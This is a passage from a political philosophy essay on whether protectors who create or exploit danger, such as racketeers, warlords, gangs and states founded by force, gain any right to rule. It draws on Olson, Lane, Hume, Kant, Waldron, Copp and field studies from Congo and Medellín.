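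Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, also judges the acts separately, and thinks this leaves no theoretical problem to solve. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that the law's main approach is still to deny the defence to someone who contrived it, because he has "unclean hands", whereas most theorists would allow the defence and punish him for contriving it.

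Ferzan accepts much of this where the danger threatens a third party. Iago, who used lies to make Othello jealous, must protect Desdemona from Othello, even if he must make sacrifices to do so. But Ferzan denies that the same analysis applies between a provoker and the person he provokes. In a hypothetical case from an American judge, a white supremacist shouts racial insults at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader until the mourners rush at him, and he then shoots several of them. Ferzan argues that the mourners do wrong by attacking him, but that he lost his right to defend himself because he knowingly and unjustifiably created the risk of their attack.

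This seems right, and it separates two kinds of ruler. A ruler who provokes a foreign invasion is in Iago's position towards his subjects and must defend them, while one who burns his subjects' crops until they revolt is closer to the man at the funeral. The second ruler can't justify emergency powers by citing the rebels' threat to him, but he must still protect bystanders endangered by the revolt.

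### A duty to contain the danger and a right to rule

Robinson was writing about punishment, not political authority, but his example shows how much someone can be required to do without gaining any authority. The man from the camper may burn the field, and he must at least try to save the town. The farmer may not stop him. But anyone else may burn the field too, and the man has no right to keep the fire brigade away if it arrives. Under a compromise that Robinson attributes to the legal scholar George Fletcher, the man would have to compensate the farmer.

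A ruler who wrongfully provoked an invasion has similar duties. He must organize the defence and accept more of the risk than he asks of others. His subjects shouldn't obstruct him, and they should often follow his directions, because ignoring them would get people killed. They owe this cooperation to one another rather than to him, like the neighbours who stay indoors while the gang is on its way. They would have the same reasons to follow a retired general who knew the ground.

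The ruler might reply that a duty is useless without the power to carry it out, which is partly true. If the man from the camper needs matches, he may take them from the farmer's barn, and a ruler who has to blow up a bridge may order people off it. But these permissions end with the emergency, like Alice's permission to take Carolyn's car, and they wouldn't normally allow the ruler to postpone an election. He might say that voting would help the invaders, but he has so much to gain from a delay that somebody else should decide.

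The position is different if a protector had authority before he helped cause the danger. Robinson discusses a Massachusetts case from 1936, *David v. Larochelle*, in which a sheriff forgot to fill in the name and time on a summons. When the man summoned didn't appear, the sheriff, unaware of his mistake, arrested him. The court held that the arrest was lawful, but that the sheriff was liable for the damage his carelessness had caused. His power to arrest came from his office, and the mistake neither removed it nor added to it. An elected government that blunders into a war can likewise keep its ordinary powers while answering for the blunder. The comparison gives much less support to a government that wanted the war. If the sheriff had left the summons blank so that he could arrest the man, many people would think the arrest itself was an abuse of his office.

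Robinson could assume that a court would deal with the person who started the fire. A ruler who commands the army may never face a court. If nobody can hold him responsible for causing the danger, treating his later acts as justified may give him everything he wanted. This is a good argument for the law's blunter rule, but forbidding him to defend the village would mostly hurt the villagers. It is better to require him to defend them and deny that this gives him any authority. Somebody must still be able to hold him responsible for the danger afterwards. A court or inquiry that existed before the emergency could do this, as long as he can't use the emergency to shut it down.

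## Whether the protected are better off, and compared with what

Whether people are better off with a protector depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare their present one. The shopkeeper is safer than she would be if the strongman went home tonight and left the gang at the bridge, but less safe than if he had never provoked the gang. If his neighbours blame him for the feud, he may answer that they are still better off with him than without him, and a protector who helped cause the danger can usually find a baseline that supports that answer.

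### Lane on the price of protection

Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice, treated governments as businesses that sell protection whether people want it or not. Tilly explains Lane's analysis with a prince who collects 75 million pounds in taxes and spends 50 million holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line. The extra 25 million is tribute, the amount a protector charges above the cost of producing protection. One of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds and gets safe access to world markets, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15. Lane called the merchant's 5-pound advantage protection rent.

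The prince can overcharge this merchant and still leave him ahead of his competitors. If a third of everyone's taxes is tribute, the merchant pays about 3.33 of his 10 pounds in tribute, which he would keep under an equally efficient prince who charged only his costs. He is still 5 pounds better off than his competitors. Neither figure measures how he would do with no prince at all.

Protection rent can also rise without making anyone safer. Lane allowed for governments that deliberately attack their merchants' competitors. Suppose the prince sends raiders against foreign ships, whose owners must then pay 20 pounds for protection instead of 15. His own merchant's rent doubles from 5 pounds to 10, although the merchant's voyages are no safer.

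Tribute is a poor guide to whether subjects are better off when the prince causes the danger, because Lane takes the danger as given when he calculates it. Suppose 30 of the 50 million pounds the prince spends on protection goes on fighting enemies his raids provoked. His tribute is still 25 million. If he charged only what protection cost him, his subjects would still be paying 30 million to fight enemies he had provoked. So a racketeer can charge a fair price, in the sense that he makes no profit on it.

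Tribute can also easily be counted as a cost. Lane pointed out that a monarch who owns the government will try to maximize tribute, while managers who own it will also raise their own wages, which count as costs. A junta that paid its officers an extra 20 million pounds would appear to take that much less in tribute. Tilly objected to Lane's calling taxpayers "customers". Lane had defended the term on the grounds that taxpayers could always refuse to pay and take the consequences, but a shopkeeper has the same choice when a strongman threatens to break his windows.

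### The same shield from different baselines

Whether a government has made its people safer can depend on the baseline. Suppose a country has an 8 percent chance of suffering a catastrophic attack in the next ten years. Its government joins an arms race, which raises the chance to 12 percent, and then builds a missile shield, which lowers it to 9 percent.

The government can truthfully say that its shield has cut the risk by a quarter, and an opponent can truthfully say that the government has left the risk an eighth higher than it found it. They disagree only about whether to compare the current risk with what it would be without the shield or with what it was before the government acted.

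The government's baseline is the right one for deciding whether to keep the shield, since citizens who tore it down because they resented the arms race would raise their own risk from 9 percent to 12. But the opponent's baseline is better for deciding whether the government has done its citizens a favour. Like someone who takes four dollars from your wallet and hands back three, the government has undone only part of the harm it caused.

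Even 8 percent may be too generous a baseline to the government. If it could have built the shield without joining the race, and the shield would still have cut the risk by a quarter, the risk would now be 6 percent. Whether 6 percent is the fairer baseline depends on whether the government owed its citizens a shield. Most people think governments owe their citizens some defence, but a private company that happened to know how to build a shield might owe them less.

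The government may also say that if it had stayed out, someone else would have raced. Suppose a reckless rival with no shield would have taken its place with probability *p*, and that the risk would then have been 12 percent. The risk without the government would have been 8(1 − *p*) + 12*p*, or 8 + 4*p* percent, which is above 9 percent whenever *p* is greater than a quarter. So the government could have reduced the risk overall even if the rival would probably have stayed out.

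That test is surprisingly easy to pass, but only if the shield works as well as the government says. If the shield lowers the risk only to 11 percent, *p* must be above three quarters. The people who have to judge the government's argument will often get their information about both the rival and the shield from that same government.

### Olson's settled bandit

Rulers look best when compared with having no order at all. Olson (1993) used this comparison in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to explain why people might prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

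Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next band would take it. Villagers who expect to lose their crop grow very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves away can take from every harvest, so he gains by leaving the villagers enough of the crop to make planting worthwhile.

Suppose a thief drives the other thieves away from a village, which would then harvest 120 sacks of grain if he took nothing. If villagers plant less as his tax rises, he has a reason to stop short of taking everything.

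| Share he takes | Harvest | He gets | Villagers keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| One sixth | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| One third | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| One half | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He does best by taking a third. If he took half, the harvest would shrink so much that he would end up with 15 sacks instead of 20.

The same share determines which public works he pays for. Since he collects a third of any increase in the harvest, he will spend a sack on the village only if it raises the harvest by at least three. He will build a bridge that costs 10 sacks and adds 36 to the harvest, because he collects 12 of the 36. He will refuse to build a ditch that costs 10 sacks and adds 24, because he would collect only 8, although the village as a whole would gain 14. Olson still thought the gains from a settled bandit's public goods were often colossal, especially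 the gain from basic order.

How well the villagers do under the bandit again depends on the comparison. Suppose he spends 10 of his 20 sacks on keeping order. A protector who charged only that cost could raise it with a tax of just under 10 percent, leaving the villagers about 92 sacks. Under the bandit they keep 40, which is 52 fewer, although he takes only 10 in tribute, because his higher tax also discourages them from planting. Lane's measure of overcharging therefore misses most of their loss. If roving bandits would have left them 5 sacks, they are still far better off with him than under anarchy.

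Olson compared autocracy with majority rule as well as with anarchy, and argued that even a selfish majority would tax less than an autocrat. Suppose an autocrat collects the most revenue at a tax rate of one third. The last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars, which costs him a dollar in other tax revenue, so he just breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the country's income in the market would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

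For small groups, the alternative may be better still. Olson thought that a population of a million couldn't create order by voluntary agreement, because each person would bear the full burden of helping but get only about a millionth of the benefit. But he noted that hunting bands of 50 or 100 people normally kept the peace without a ruler. A street with a dozen shops is more like the hunting band. If the shopkeepers could organize their own night watch, the strongman should have to show that he is better than the watch, even if he has broken it up.

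Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state". He wrote that a settled bandit is less like a wolf among elk than like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is fair, but ranchers also slaughter their cattle, and an autocrat who expects to lose power soon will similarly seize his subjects' property. Suppose a villager's cow is worth 30 sacks of grain and brings the bandit 3 sacks a year in tax. If he expects to rule for twenty years, he gains more by collecting 60 sacks in tax than by taking the cow. If he expects to rule for five, the tax would bring only 15 sacks, so he gains more by taking it. Olson concluded that subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

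Olson says little about how much of the danger came from the bandit himself, who used to rove before he settled down. If five bands raid a valley and one of them settles in a village and keeps out the other four, the villagers escape raids by all five, but the settled bandit can claim credit for stopping only four, because the fifth band was his own. Olson was explaining why people put up with such rulers, and he didn't think people's preference for them over roving bandits gave the rulers a right to anything. He wrote that the Chinese warlords "had no claim to legitimacy".

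### Armed groups in eastern Congo

There is better evidence on more recent bandits. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used changes in the prices of coltan and gold to study when armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo settle down to tax and protect people. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide, while a miner can easily hide a day's gold.

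Ten surveyors visited 239 villages with a total of 411 mining sites. Village elders and people who worked in mining helped them reconstruct who had attacked, taxed and guarded each place in every year since 1995. The surveyors also interviewed six to eight households privately in each village. Memory is a weak source for exact figures, and Sánchez de la Sierra found recollections of local mineral prices so unreliable that he based his main results on US prices.

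In 2000, after Sony announced its PlayStation 2 console, buyers rushed for coltan. The price rose from $90 a kilogram to $590 before collapsing at the end of the year. Armed groups first fought over the mines. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The groups then settled at the coltan mines, taxed bags of coltan at roadblocks and guarded the miners. When the price of gold rose later in the decade, they couldn't find the gold to tax it, so they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money.

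This fits Olson's theory well. It also shows that people near the coltan mines needed protection partly because so many armed men were competing to tax them.

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare with an index that combined records of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving into the village. Villages under a local or regional militia scored 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores typically vary) higher than they would have with no settled group. The gain was 0.32 under units of the Congolese army, many of which ran illegal taxes and protection rackets of their own. Villages under groups from outside the area, which often represented foreign ethnic groups, showed no detectable gain.

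Armed groups might have chosen villages that were about to do well. To account for this possibility, he looked at what happened after a 2003 peace agreement required several groups to leave. By this method, a militia's presence raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while the effect of the main outside group was again indistinguishable from zero. The militia estimate assumes that the agreement affected these villages differently from other villages only by removing the militias, which is hard to be sure of at the end of a war.

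In the 106 villages of North Kivu, the surveyors also asked households whether they had considered each group that controlled their village legitimate.

| Group in control | Years in which it guarded the village | Cases in which households called it legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Village militia | 59% | 75% |
| Congolese army | 72% | 69% |
| Regional militia | 28% | 20% |
| Outside group | 29% | 17% |

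Households mostly approved of the groups that guarded their homes, but for the militias, approval did not match measured benefit. Regional militias, which few households called legitimate, accounted for the militias' effect on welfare. Village militias had no detectable effect, perhaps because they were too weak to protect people well. Villagers formed these militias themselves, and 93 percent of the leading members shared the village chief's ethnicity, so people may have cared more about who guarded them than about how much richer it made them.

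All these comparisons are between wartime conditions. Even a village without a settled group could be raided by other groups. Most of the attacks in the survey came from groups that didn't control the village they attacked, and some of those groups may have been guarding a different village at the time. A militia could therefore make its own village safer and the next one more dangerous. If every village had such a militia, each could be right to keep it, even if all of them would be better off with no militias at all.

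*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, found that after a military operation stopped rebels from collecting taxes, the rebels plundered the same citizens they had been taxing. An earlier version of the work, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, concluded that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only when they expect to keep stealing securely for a long time, much as Olson predicted.

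A government planning such an operation has to take the plunder seriously, because its citizens will suffer it. Negotiating with the rebels avoided the plunder, but Henn and colleagues found that negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. The rebels do not benefit anyone by holding back from plunder. Villagers may be better off paying them than being robbed by them, but only in the way that the shopkeeper is better off paying the strongman than having his windows broken.

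### Gangs in Medellín

Unlike eastern Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas, Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a professional bureaucracy and plenty of tax revenue. Yet nearly every poor or middle-income neighbourhood has one of the city's about 350 small gangs, called combos. They mainly sell drugs, but many also break up fights, settle quarrels between neighbours, collect debts and punish thieves. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and, in 2019, surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

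The survey asked how often the city and the gang responded to 17 kinds of trouble, on a scale from 0 for never to 1 for always. The city averaged 0.41 and the gangs 0.34. In 31 percent of neighbourhoods, the gang was more responsive than the city. Residents rated the gangs as faster, at 0.54 against the city's 0.38, perhaps because many city offices close at night and on holidays.

People call the gang's weekly fee a *vacuna*, or vaccine. Among those who paid, the typical fee was about 1 dollar for a household and 2 dollars for a business, or roughly 3 percent of the business's profits. City taxes were about 6 percent of profits. Although 89 percent of businesses disapproved of the fee, only 27 percent thought it was too high, compared with 54 percent who thought city taxes were too high.

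Gang leaders told Blattman and colleagues that some gangs offer protection at a discount because an orderly neighbourhood gives the police fewer reasons to visit, which is good for drug sales. By Lane's measure, these gangs may take very little tribute. But the drug trade, their main business, also brings disorder, so residents are partly paying for relief from a problem the gangs create. Outsiders such as bus lines and delivery drivers do worse, since most gangs charge them heavily and seldom do anything for them in return.

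Only 46 percent of respondents agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its gang. Some of the others said they feared the power vacuum it would leave. But the question didn't specify what would follow the gang's removal. Two people who agree completely about what their gang does could reasonably give different answers if one imagines the gang from the next street moving in and the other imagines a city with no gangs.

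Blattman and colleagues also asked whether more government would reduce gang rule. In 1987 the city redrew its internal districts, so some blocks relied on more distant police stations and city offices than blocks just across the new border. Over the next three decades the city nearly tripled the number of police officers per resident and greatly increased security spending. The researchers compared more than 500 pairs of nearby blocks, one on each side of a new border.

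The researchers found that gangs governed more where the state was closer. Residents of blocks 400 metres nearer to the state's offices, the typical difference, reported about 24 percent more gang services. They also reported about 11 percent more state services, though that difference could be due to chance. The gangs' response was strongest where the researchers predicted the largest drug profits. This supports the leaders' account, since gangs with more to lose from police visits have more reason to keep the streets quiet. But no block-level records of gangs exist from before 1987, so the researchers had to assume that the new borders didn't follow gang territory.

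On average, being closer to the state didn't change the legitimacy of either the city or the gangs. Both gained legitimacy in areas with little drug trade, but both lost it near the big drug markets, even though the gangs there were doing more. Gang leaders had told the researchers that good service made residents loyal. There was little support for this in the survey, although the gangs might have been even less popular if they had done nothing.

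A shorter effort by the city achieved less. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Medellín sent many more civilian staff into 40 neighbourhoods for 20 months. Compared with 40 other neighbourhoods, there was no average effect on security or on the city's legitimacy. Where the state had been weak to begin with, the effects ranged from none to harmful, apparently because the city raised expectations and then failed to meet them.

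Cutting off the gangs' drug income might give them less reason to govern, but Blattman and colleagues warn that it could also make them more abusive, since they would have less need to keep residents content. They think this may help explain why gangs in El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, have extorted people so heavily. As in Congo, part of the case for leaving the gang in place is that it might do more harm otherwise.

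### From benefit and approval to a right to rule

In the Medellín study, "legitimacy" means the average of residents' answers about trust, fairness and satisfaction, including how they thought their neighbours felt. The gangs scored 0.43 and the city 0.58. These scores measure approval. A resident can trust the gang to catch a burglar, and rate it highly for that, without thinking she has a duty to obey it. Her answer to a direct question about that duty would show what she believes, but she could be mistaken.

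Approval is also hard to interpret when the group has worked to produce it. In eastern Congo, settled groups ran propaganda campaigns in 41 percent of cases and hunted down hostile spiritual leaders in 17 percent. Williams's critical theory principle would discount acceptance that a group's own power produced. A survey could help apply the principle, for example by comparing villages where a group ran a campaign with similar villages where it didn't. Somebody would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

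The evidence of benefit is limited in a different way, because the welfare figures are averages. A village can gain on average while some families lose, such as a family that loses its quarrels because the neighbours hired the gang first. Even Raz, whose theory makes authority depend on how well it serves people, would want to know whether each particular person does better by following the group's orders, and on which matters.

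Suppose researchers filled all these gaps and found two groups with identical results. Both cut burglary by the same amount, charge a dollar a week, and score 0.6 for trust and fairness. One is a night watch whose members the residents chose and can dismiss. The other is a combo, which residents have few means of controlling, as Blattman and colleagues note. Anyone who thinks the watch has a better claim to give orders must be relying on something these measures leave out. The view that the two claims are equal also rests on a moral assumption, that only results matter.

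Surveys can still provide facts necessary for the moral argument. About half of the respondents in Medellín expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay the gang's fee. The rest expected only that the gang would stop protecting them. Two neighbours might each pay a dollar a week, get the same service and give the gang the same score, even though one could stop paying and lose only the service, while the other pays partly to avoid a beating.

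## Whether an origin in extortion taints later rule

Suppose the strongman retires and his daughter takes over. She has never broken a window, and nobody else on the street has for twenty years. The shopkeepers still pay 50 dollars a week, and her guards catch burglars. How much her father's extortion counts against her depends partly on what would happen if a shopkeeper stopped paying.

### A past wrong and a continuing racket

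Whether the extortion has ended depends on what the daughter would do if a shopkeeper stopped paying. If she would only stop guarding the shop, it is over, though she may still owe something to the people her father robbed. If she would send someone to break the windows, the racket continues, and the only reason she hasn't had to is that everyone remembers her father. Twenty years could pass without violence in either case, so a lack of violence is poor evidence that a racket has ended.

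The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, similarly separates demands for compensation for an injustice that began and ended in the past from demands to stop an injustice that is said to be still going on. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, reserves the term "historical injustice" for wrongs between groups that happened so long ago that many of the participants are beyond punishment or reparation. The father's extortion is too recent to count, since he is alive and could give the money back.

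In an awkward middle case, the father drove two honest guard firms off the street, and they never returned. The daughter threatens nobody, but her customers have no other firm to hire. She still benefits from the extortion even though it has stopped, and many states are in roughly this position.

### Hume on governments founded by force

Hobbes gave a common reason for disregarding a government's origins, which is that hardly any government could survive an inquiry into them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), wrote that almost all governments on record began in usurpation or conquest, without even a pretence of fair consent. He explained how a bold man could rule a population a hundred times larger than his following. The usurper keeps his opponents from meeting, and even his own helpers may want him gone, but none of them knows that the others feel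 the same. Hume included the Revolution of 1688, which many of his contemporaries admired, because a majority of seven hundred people had changed the succession for nearly ten million.

Hume thought that people must obey their rulers and keep their promises because society couldn't survive if they didn't. Basing the duty to obey on a promise therefore only adds a step, since the reason promises bind would also explain obedience directly.

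This shows that people need some government, but not which one. Hume admitted that the question of which one is often very difficult, and he relied heavily on long possession to answer it. If a ruler's ancestors have governed for many ages, his subjects need no further proof of his title, even if historians find that the family began with violence. Hume compared this to owning land, where every title, traced back far enough, rests on some fraud or injustice, and tracing them all would be too great a burden for any society.

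It is less clear what the passage of time contributes. Hume said that people first obey a new ruler from fear and gradually come to regard his family as lawful. They consent because they think he already has a right to rule, so their consent can't have given him that right. But this describes a change of opinion, and Simmons and Williams both gave reasons to distrust opinions that a ruler's own power has produced. Hume would have replied that general opinion is the only standard available for moral questions. That is hard to accept, because it implies that slavery was permissible wherever nearly everyone approved of it.

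Some of Hume's own examples also count against long possession as a source of authority. He imagined a usurper whose disciplined troops keep anyone from complaining for ten or twelve years, although his subjects hate him and would welcome the old prince back. Hume used the case to show that living quietly under a ruler isn't the same as consenting to him, but it also shows that quiet isn't a sign of allegiance. The house of Lancaster held the English throne for about sixty years, yet its rivals seemed to gain supporters. Hume also observed that his contemporaries blamed supporters of the exiled Stuarts for backing a family that the nation had justly expelled, not for holding out so long. Those critics were judging a dynasty by how it lost power, although long possession is supposed to make such inquiries unnecessary.

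Hume's point about stability still holds despite these objections. If reopening the question of who rules would start a war, people have a good reason to leave a settled ruler alone. That reason is much weaker where they can replace him peacefully, and Hume noted that changing the succession is less dangerous in a free government because other parts of the constitution keep the government stable. The daughter can't say that asking about her father would bring back chaos if her customers could hire someone else next month.

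### Kant's warning to subjects

Kant, in *Philosophy of Law*, also told subjects not to inquire too closely into where their ruler's power came from, mainly because he thought they had no standing to judge it. He held that a people can rightfully judge the supreme power only if a common lawmaking will already unites them. In his view, the present ruler embodies that will, so they can't judge differently from him. If they tried, they would be judges in their own case. Kant concluded that people have a duty to obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may", and that the state could rightly punish a subject who investigated its beginnings and rebelled because of what he found.

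Kant held that revolution is always wrong, even when it succeeds, but that its unlawful beginning doesn't then release subjects from obeying the new constitution. The deposed monarch retains his rights if he keeps pressing his claim, because the rebellion against him was unjust. Subjects can therefore owe obedience to rulers who are still wronging the king they overthrew.

An obvious objection to Kant's view is that it rewards whoever wins, since a successful usurper can immediately demand the obedience that people owed the ruler he overthrew. Kant would answer that a right to resist the highest authority is worse, because it would put someone else above that authority and destroy the legal order. He did allow subjects to complain, their representatives to refuse some of the executive's demands, and the legislature to depose the head of the executive, though not to punish him. But if one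 part of a government can remove another without destroying the legal order, it is hard to see why no lawful body could ever judge the legislature.

Kant's warning against questioning how a ruler came to power also does little to protect a strongman. Kant addressed it to people who already live under public law, and a threat to break windows isn't law, so the baker he threatens may ask how the strongman came to be in charge. The warning would begin to protect the strongman's family if they set up courts and issued statutes, which a prosperous racket could probably afford to do.

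### Waldron's waterholes

Waldron gives a reason to disregard some unjust origins that doesn't depend on the fear of disorder. In his example, several groups on a plain each own a waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone. Group F, out of greed, forces its way into group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. Justice now requires G to share its water with everyone nearby, including F, so F's use of the water is no longer unjust. G may still deserve compensation for the invasion.

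Waldron says that circumstances have superseded the injustice. A drought can do this in one season, so the passage of time matters little. His argument that this can happen is strong. Nearly everyone would agree that G, as owner, must share with innocent neighbours in a drought. Circumstances therefore affect what owners may keep for themselves, so they must also affect what counts as trespassing.

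In a harder version, F could have walked to a distant waterhole from home, and it is stranded at G's only because it invaded. Waldron allows that the invaders may deserve less, but their infant children have done nothing wrong and would die on the journey. G must give the children water even though their parents' crime put them there. A wrong can therefore help create the circumstances that supersede it.

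One objection is that Waldron's thesis rewards people who commit an injustice and hold on for long enough. Waldron addresses this objection when discussing Israeli settlements in the Occupied Territories, which he considers unjust. He replies that his thesis doesn't excuse a present injustice. People should stop and reverse it, and the prospect that it will become irreversible makes this more urgent. If they fail and circumstances change, he argues, refusing to do what justice then requires in order to deter others would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals. This reply is convincing for the children at the waterhole, but much less so for a strongman who drove off every other guard and now points out that the street has nobody else, since he is himself one of the invaders.

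Even where Waldron is right, it isn't clear how much he has shown about the right to rule. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron establishes only that an unjustly produced distribution of property may become just in certain limited circumstances. Li similarly objects that the newcomers may gain a right to stay and share resources without anyone gaining a right to impose a system of coercion on the rest. F's children may be entitled to drink without F's chief being entitled to decide how much everyone else drinks. Waldron himself suggests that G should draw up the rations in a version of the story without an invasion. His thesis therefore supports the strongman's daughter's claim to keep living on the street more than any claim to keep running it.

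### A state founded by a cartel

The philosopher David Copp (1999), in *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, imagines that a drug-smuggling cartel overthrows the elected government of a country called Exemplar and sets up a dictatorship. Before the coup, the smugglers had no right to give anyone orders. Overthrowing the government didn't give them that right, and neither does calling their demands laws. Copp adds that governing well wouldn't be enough either. If the cartel served people's goals exactly as well as the old government had, most of us would still think that only the old government had a right to rule.

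The American philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed that states should recognize a new state only if it did not come into being by usurping a legitimate one. Without such a rule, a legitimate state would have little protection against anyone who could seize its territory and then govern it decently.

The condition is narrower than a demand for clean origins, because it excludes only usurpers. It doesn't count against people who overthrow a tyranny, or against a medieval king who defeated other warlords, if none of them had a right to rule either. But it also doesn't count against a strongman who moves into a street with no night watch and breaks windows, because he hasn't usurped anybody.

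Li considers a similar rule, that a state can never justify its rule over land it took from another state, and finds it too rigid. The rule would reopen many settled borders, and the records needed to apply it have often disappeared. One could reply that governments should apply Buchanan's condition only to new states, when they are deciding whether to recognize them and the evidence is fresh. That makes the condition workable, but it doesn't explain how a state that failed it could ever become legitimate.

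Copp thinks a state that began in extortion can become legitimate. If the smugglers' grandchildren gradually introduce democracy and civil rights, he finds it plausible that their state could become as legitimate as Exemplar was, especially since Exemplar probably had an unsavoury start too. A legitimate state would also plausibly lose its legitimacy if a gang secretly took it over and perverted its constitution without changing its wording.

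But Copp's own theory implies that the cartel's state could become legitimate before the grandchildren's generation, perhaps within a very short time. He argues that societies need states, and that this need supports a moral duty to obey innocent laws, such as a law requiring drivers to have a licence. The cartel has no right to rule while Exemplar survives underground as a workable alternative. Once Exemplar is gone and the cartel is in control, the cartel's state becomes legitimate because no other state can meet the society's needs.

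This means that the cartel can gain a right to rule by arresting the last members of the underground government, because that removes the main obstacle to its own legitimacy. Copp holds that no other party can extinguish a legitimate state's rights, but that does not protect a state that has ceased to exist.

Copp can reply that legitimacy, as he understands it, doesn't permit a state to govern badly. People may have good reason to break even innocent laws, and they may be justified in replacing the government by unconstitutional means. He compares them to passengers in a leaky boat with no other boat available. They should usually follow the captain's orders, but they may mutiny if he is bad enough. Hume used a ship to make a different point, that a man carried aboard asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Copp's passengers have reason to follow orders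 whether or not they consented, but they would have the same reason to follow any competent sailor who took the wheel. Copp's theory also normally forbids other states to interfere with a legitimate state, so it would give substantial protection to smugglers who had just destroyed a democracy.

### Li on whitewashing an annexation

Li thinks the trouble comes from judging states only by the benefits they provide. Suppose a state annexes a province by force and then governs it well. If good government is enough to justify coercion, the state has justified its presence there and has alone decided how to make up for the annexation, which Li calls whitewashing.

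Allowing later good government to legitimize the seizure of a province lets the state profit from its own wrong, since it could offer that government only because it had seized the province and shut out everybody else. It also encourages states to seize land first and learn to govern it later. Li accepts that some colonial regimes built useful infrastructure, improved public safety and ended cruel practices. But the colonizer has no standing to cite these things in its own defence, because it could take credit for them only after displacing whatever was there before.

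Li concludes that the annexed people must actually accept the new rule before the state can justify coercing them. Compensation can't replace acceptance, because a state that sets its own compensation still profits from the annexation, though it pays more for it. Similarly, an apology can't reconcile two people unless the injured one accepts it.

A critic might say that people need some state, so it is unreasonable to reject one that governs well. Li answers, much as Simmons answered Kant, that people can reject this state without rejecting every state.

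It is harder to say when, if ever, a state's origin would stop counting against it. Li imagines someone born ten years after an annexation, into a community that avoids the new state's police and courts and doesn't speak the language of its public offices. This person has reason to resent the state even if it performs its tasks competently. Li also allows that later generations may withdraw an acceptance that their parents gave. Li describes the consequence as a standing responsibility to seek people's acceptance, though it could seem to give any descendant a veto over the government of millions. That responsibility seems fair to ask of an annexing state, but it doesn't settle how many refusals would make the state's coercion unjustified.

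### Protection that subjects forced rulers to concede

Copp's grandchildren reform their state without anyone forcing them. Tilly thought that European rulers usually reformed only under pressure. They conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal when ordinary people vigorously resisted war making and the expansion of state power. Resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. Because the gentry mobilized against Charles I, the English Revolution of 1640 affected political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had.

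Rulers had to bargain with their subjects because they needed their men and money to fight wars. These bargains left rulers vulnerable to courts and assemblies, and to people who could withhold credit, services or expertise. Tilly contrasted these rulers with those of many newer states, whose armies came largely from foreign patrons. The newer rulers had less need to bargain with their subjects, and their armed forces often overshadowed every other organization in the country.

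Such concessions reduce the wrong, but they don't make up for the earlier extortion or give the strongman a right to what he still takes. If the shopkeepers protest and he cuts his fee from 50 dollars to 20, he has given up 30 dollars that were never his and is still extorting the other 20.

Other concessions may lead to legitimate authority. Suppose the shopkeepers win the power to inspect his accounts, set his fee by a vote, take complaints about his guards to a magistrate, and dismiss him. If he can take these powers back whenever he likes, they are only favours. If he can't, control of the guards has largely passed to the shopkeepers, and he works for them. He may then have legitimate authority over when they close, but it comes from their control over him rather than from the fact that he gave way, so it would be just as legitimate if he had been honest from the beginning.

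The price of protection does not reliably show whether control has passed in this way. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level, even though the government needed Parliament's approval to collect them.

Who won the concessions also matters. Rulers extended protection selectively, and their chief supporters were typically landlords, churchmen and the king's own armed men. Tilly noted that when a state sided with one class against another, its campaign against rivals at home left some people less protected. A king who answered to a parliament of landowners might have had a fair claim to authority over them but been little better than a racketeer to their tenants. By 1840 the British Crown was one of the more constrained in Europe, but nearly all the people who could constrain it lived in Britain.

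### Four conditions, tested on New Zealand

These arguments suggest four conditions for removing the taint of an origin in extortion. The wrong must have stopped, the victims must have received reparations, the ruler must answer to the people it rules, and they must freely accept its rule. Hume and Kant asked for less, and a ruler could satisfy Copp's theory as soon as the old state had disappeared.

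New Zealand is a good test because British rule there began with an offer of protection. According to Waldron, who is descended from settlers and says this affects his views, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty in the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi and gave the Crown first claim to buy their land. In return, the Crown promised to protect their property, chiefly authority and way of life.

The Crown then became a serious danger to the property it had promised to protect. It acquired 34 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for just over 14,750 pounds, about a tenth of a penny an acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. In the North Island, Māori resistance to settlement led to a war, which the British won after several years. The protector had again created much of the danger, though this wasn't quite a protection racket in Tilly's sense, since the Crown took land instead of charging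 a fee to leave people alone.

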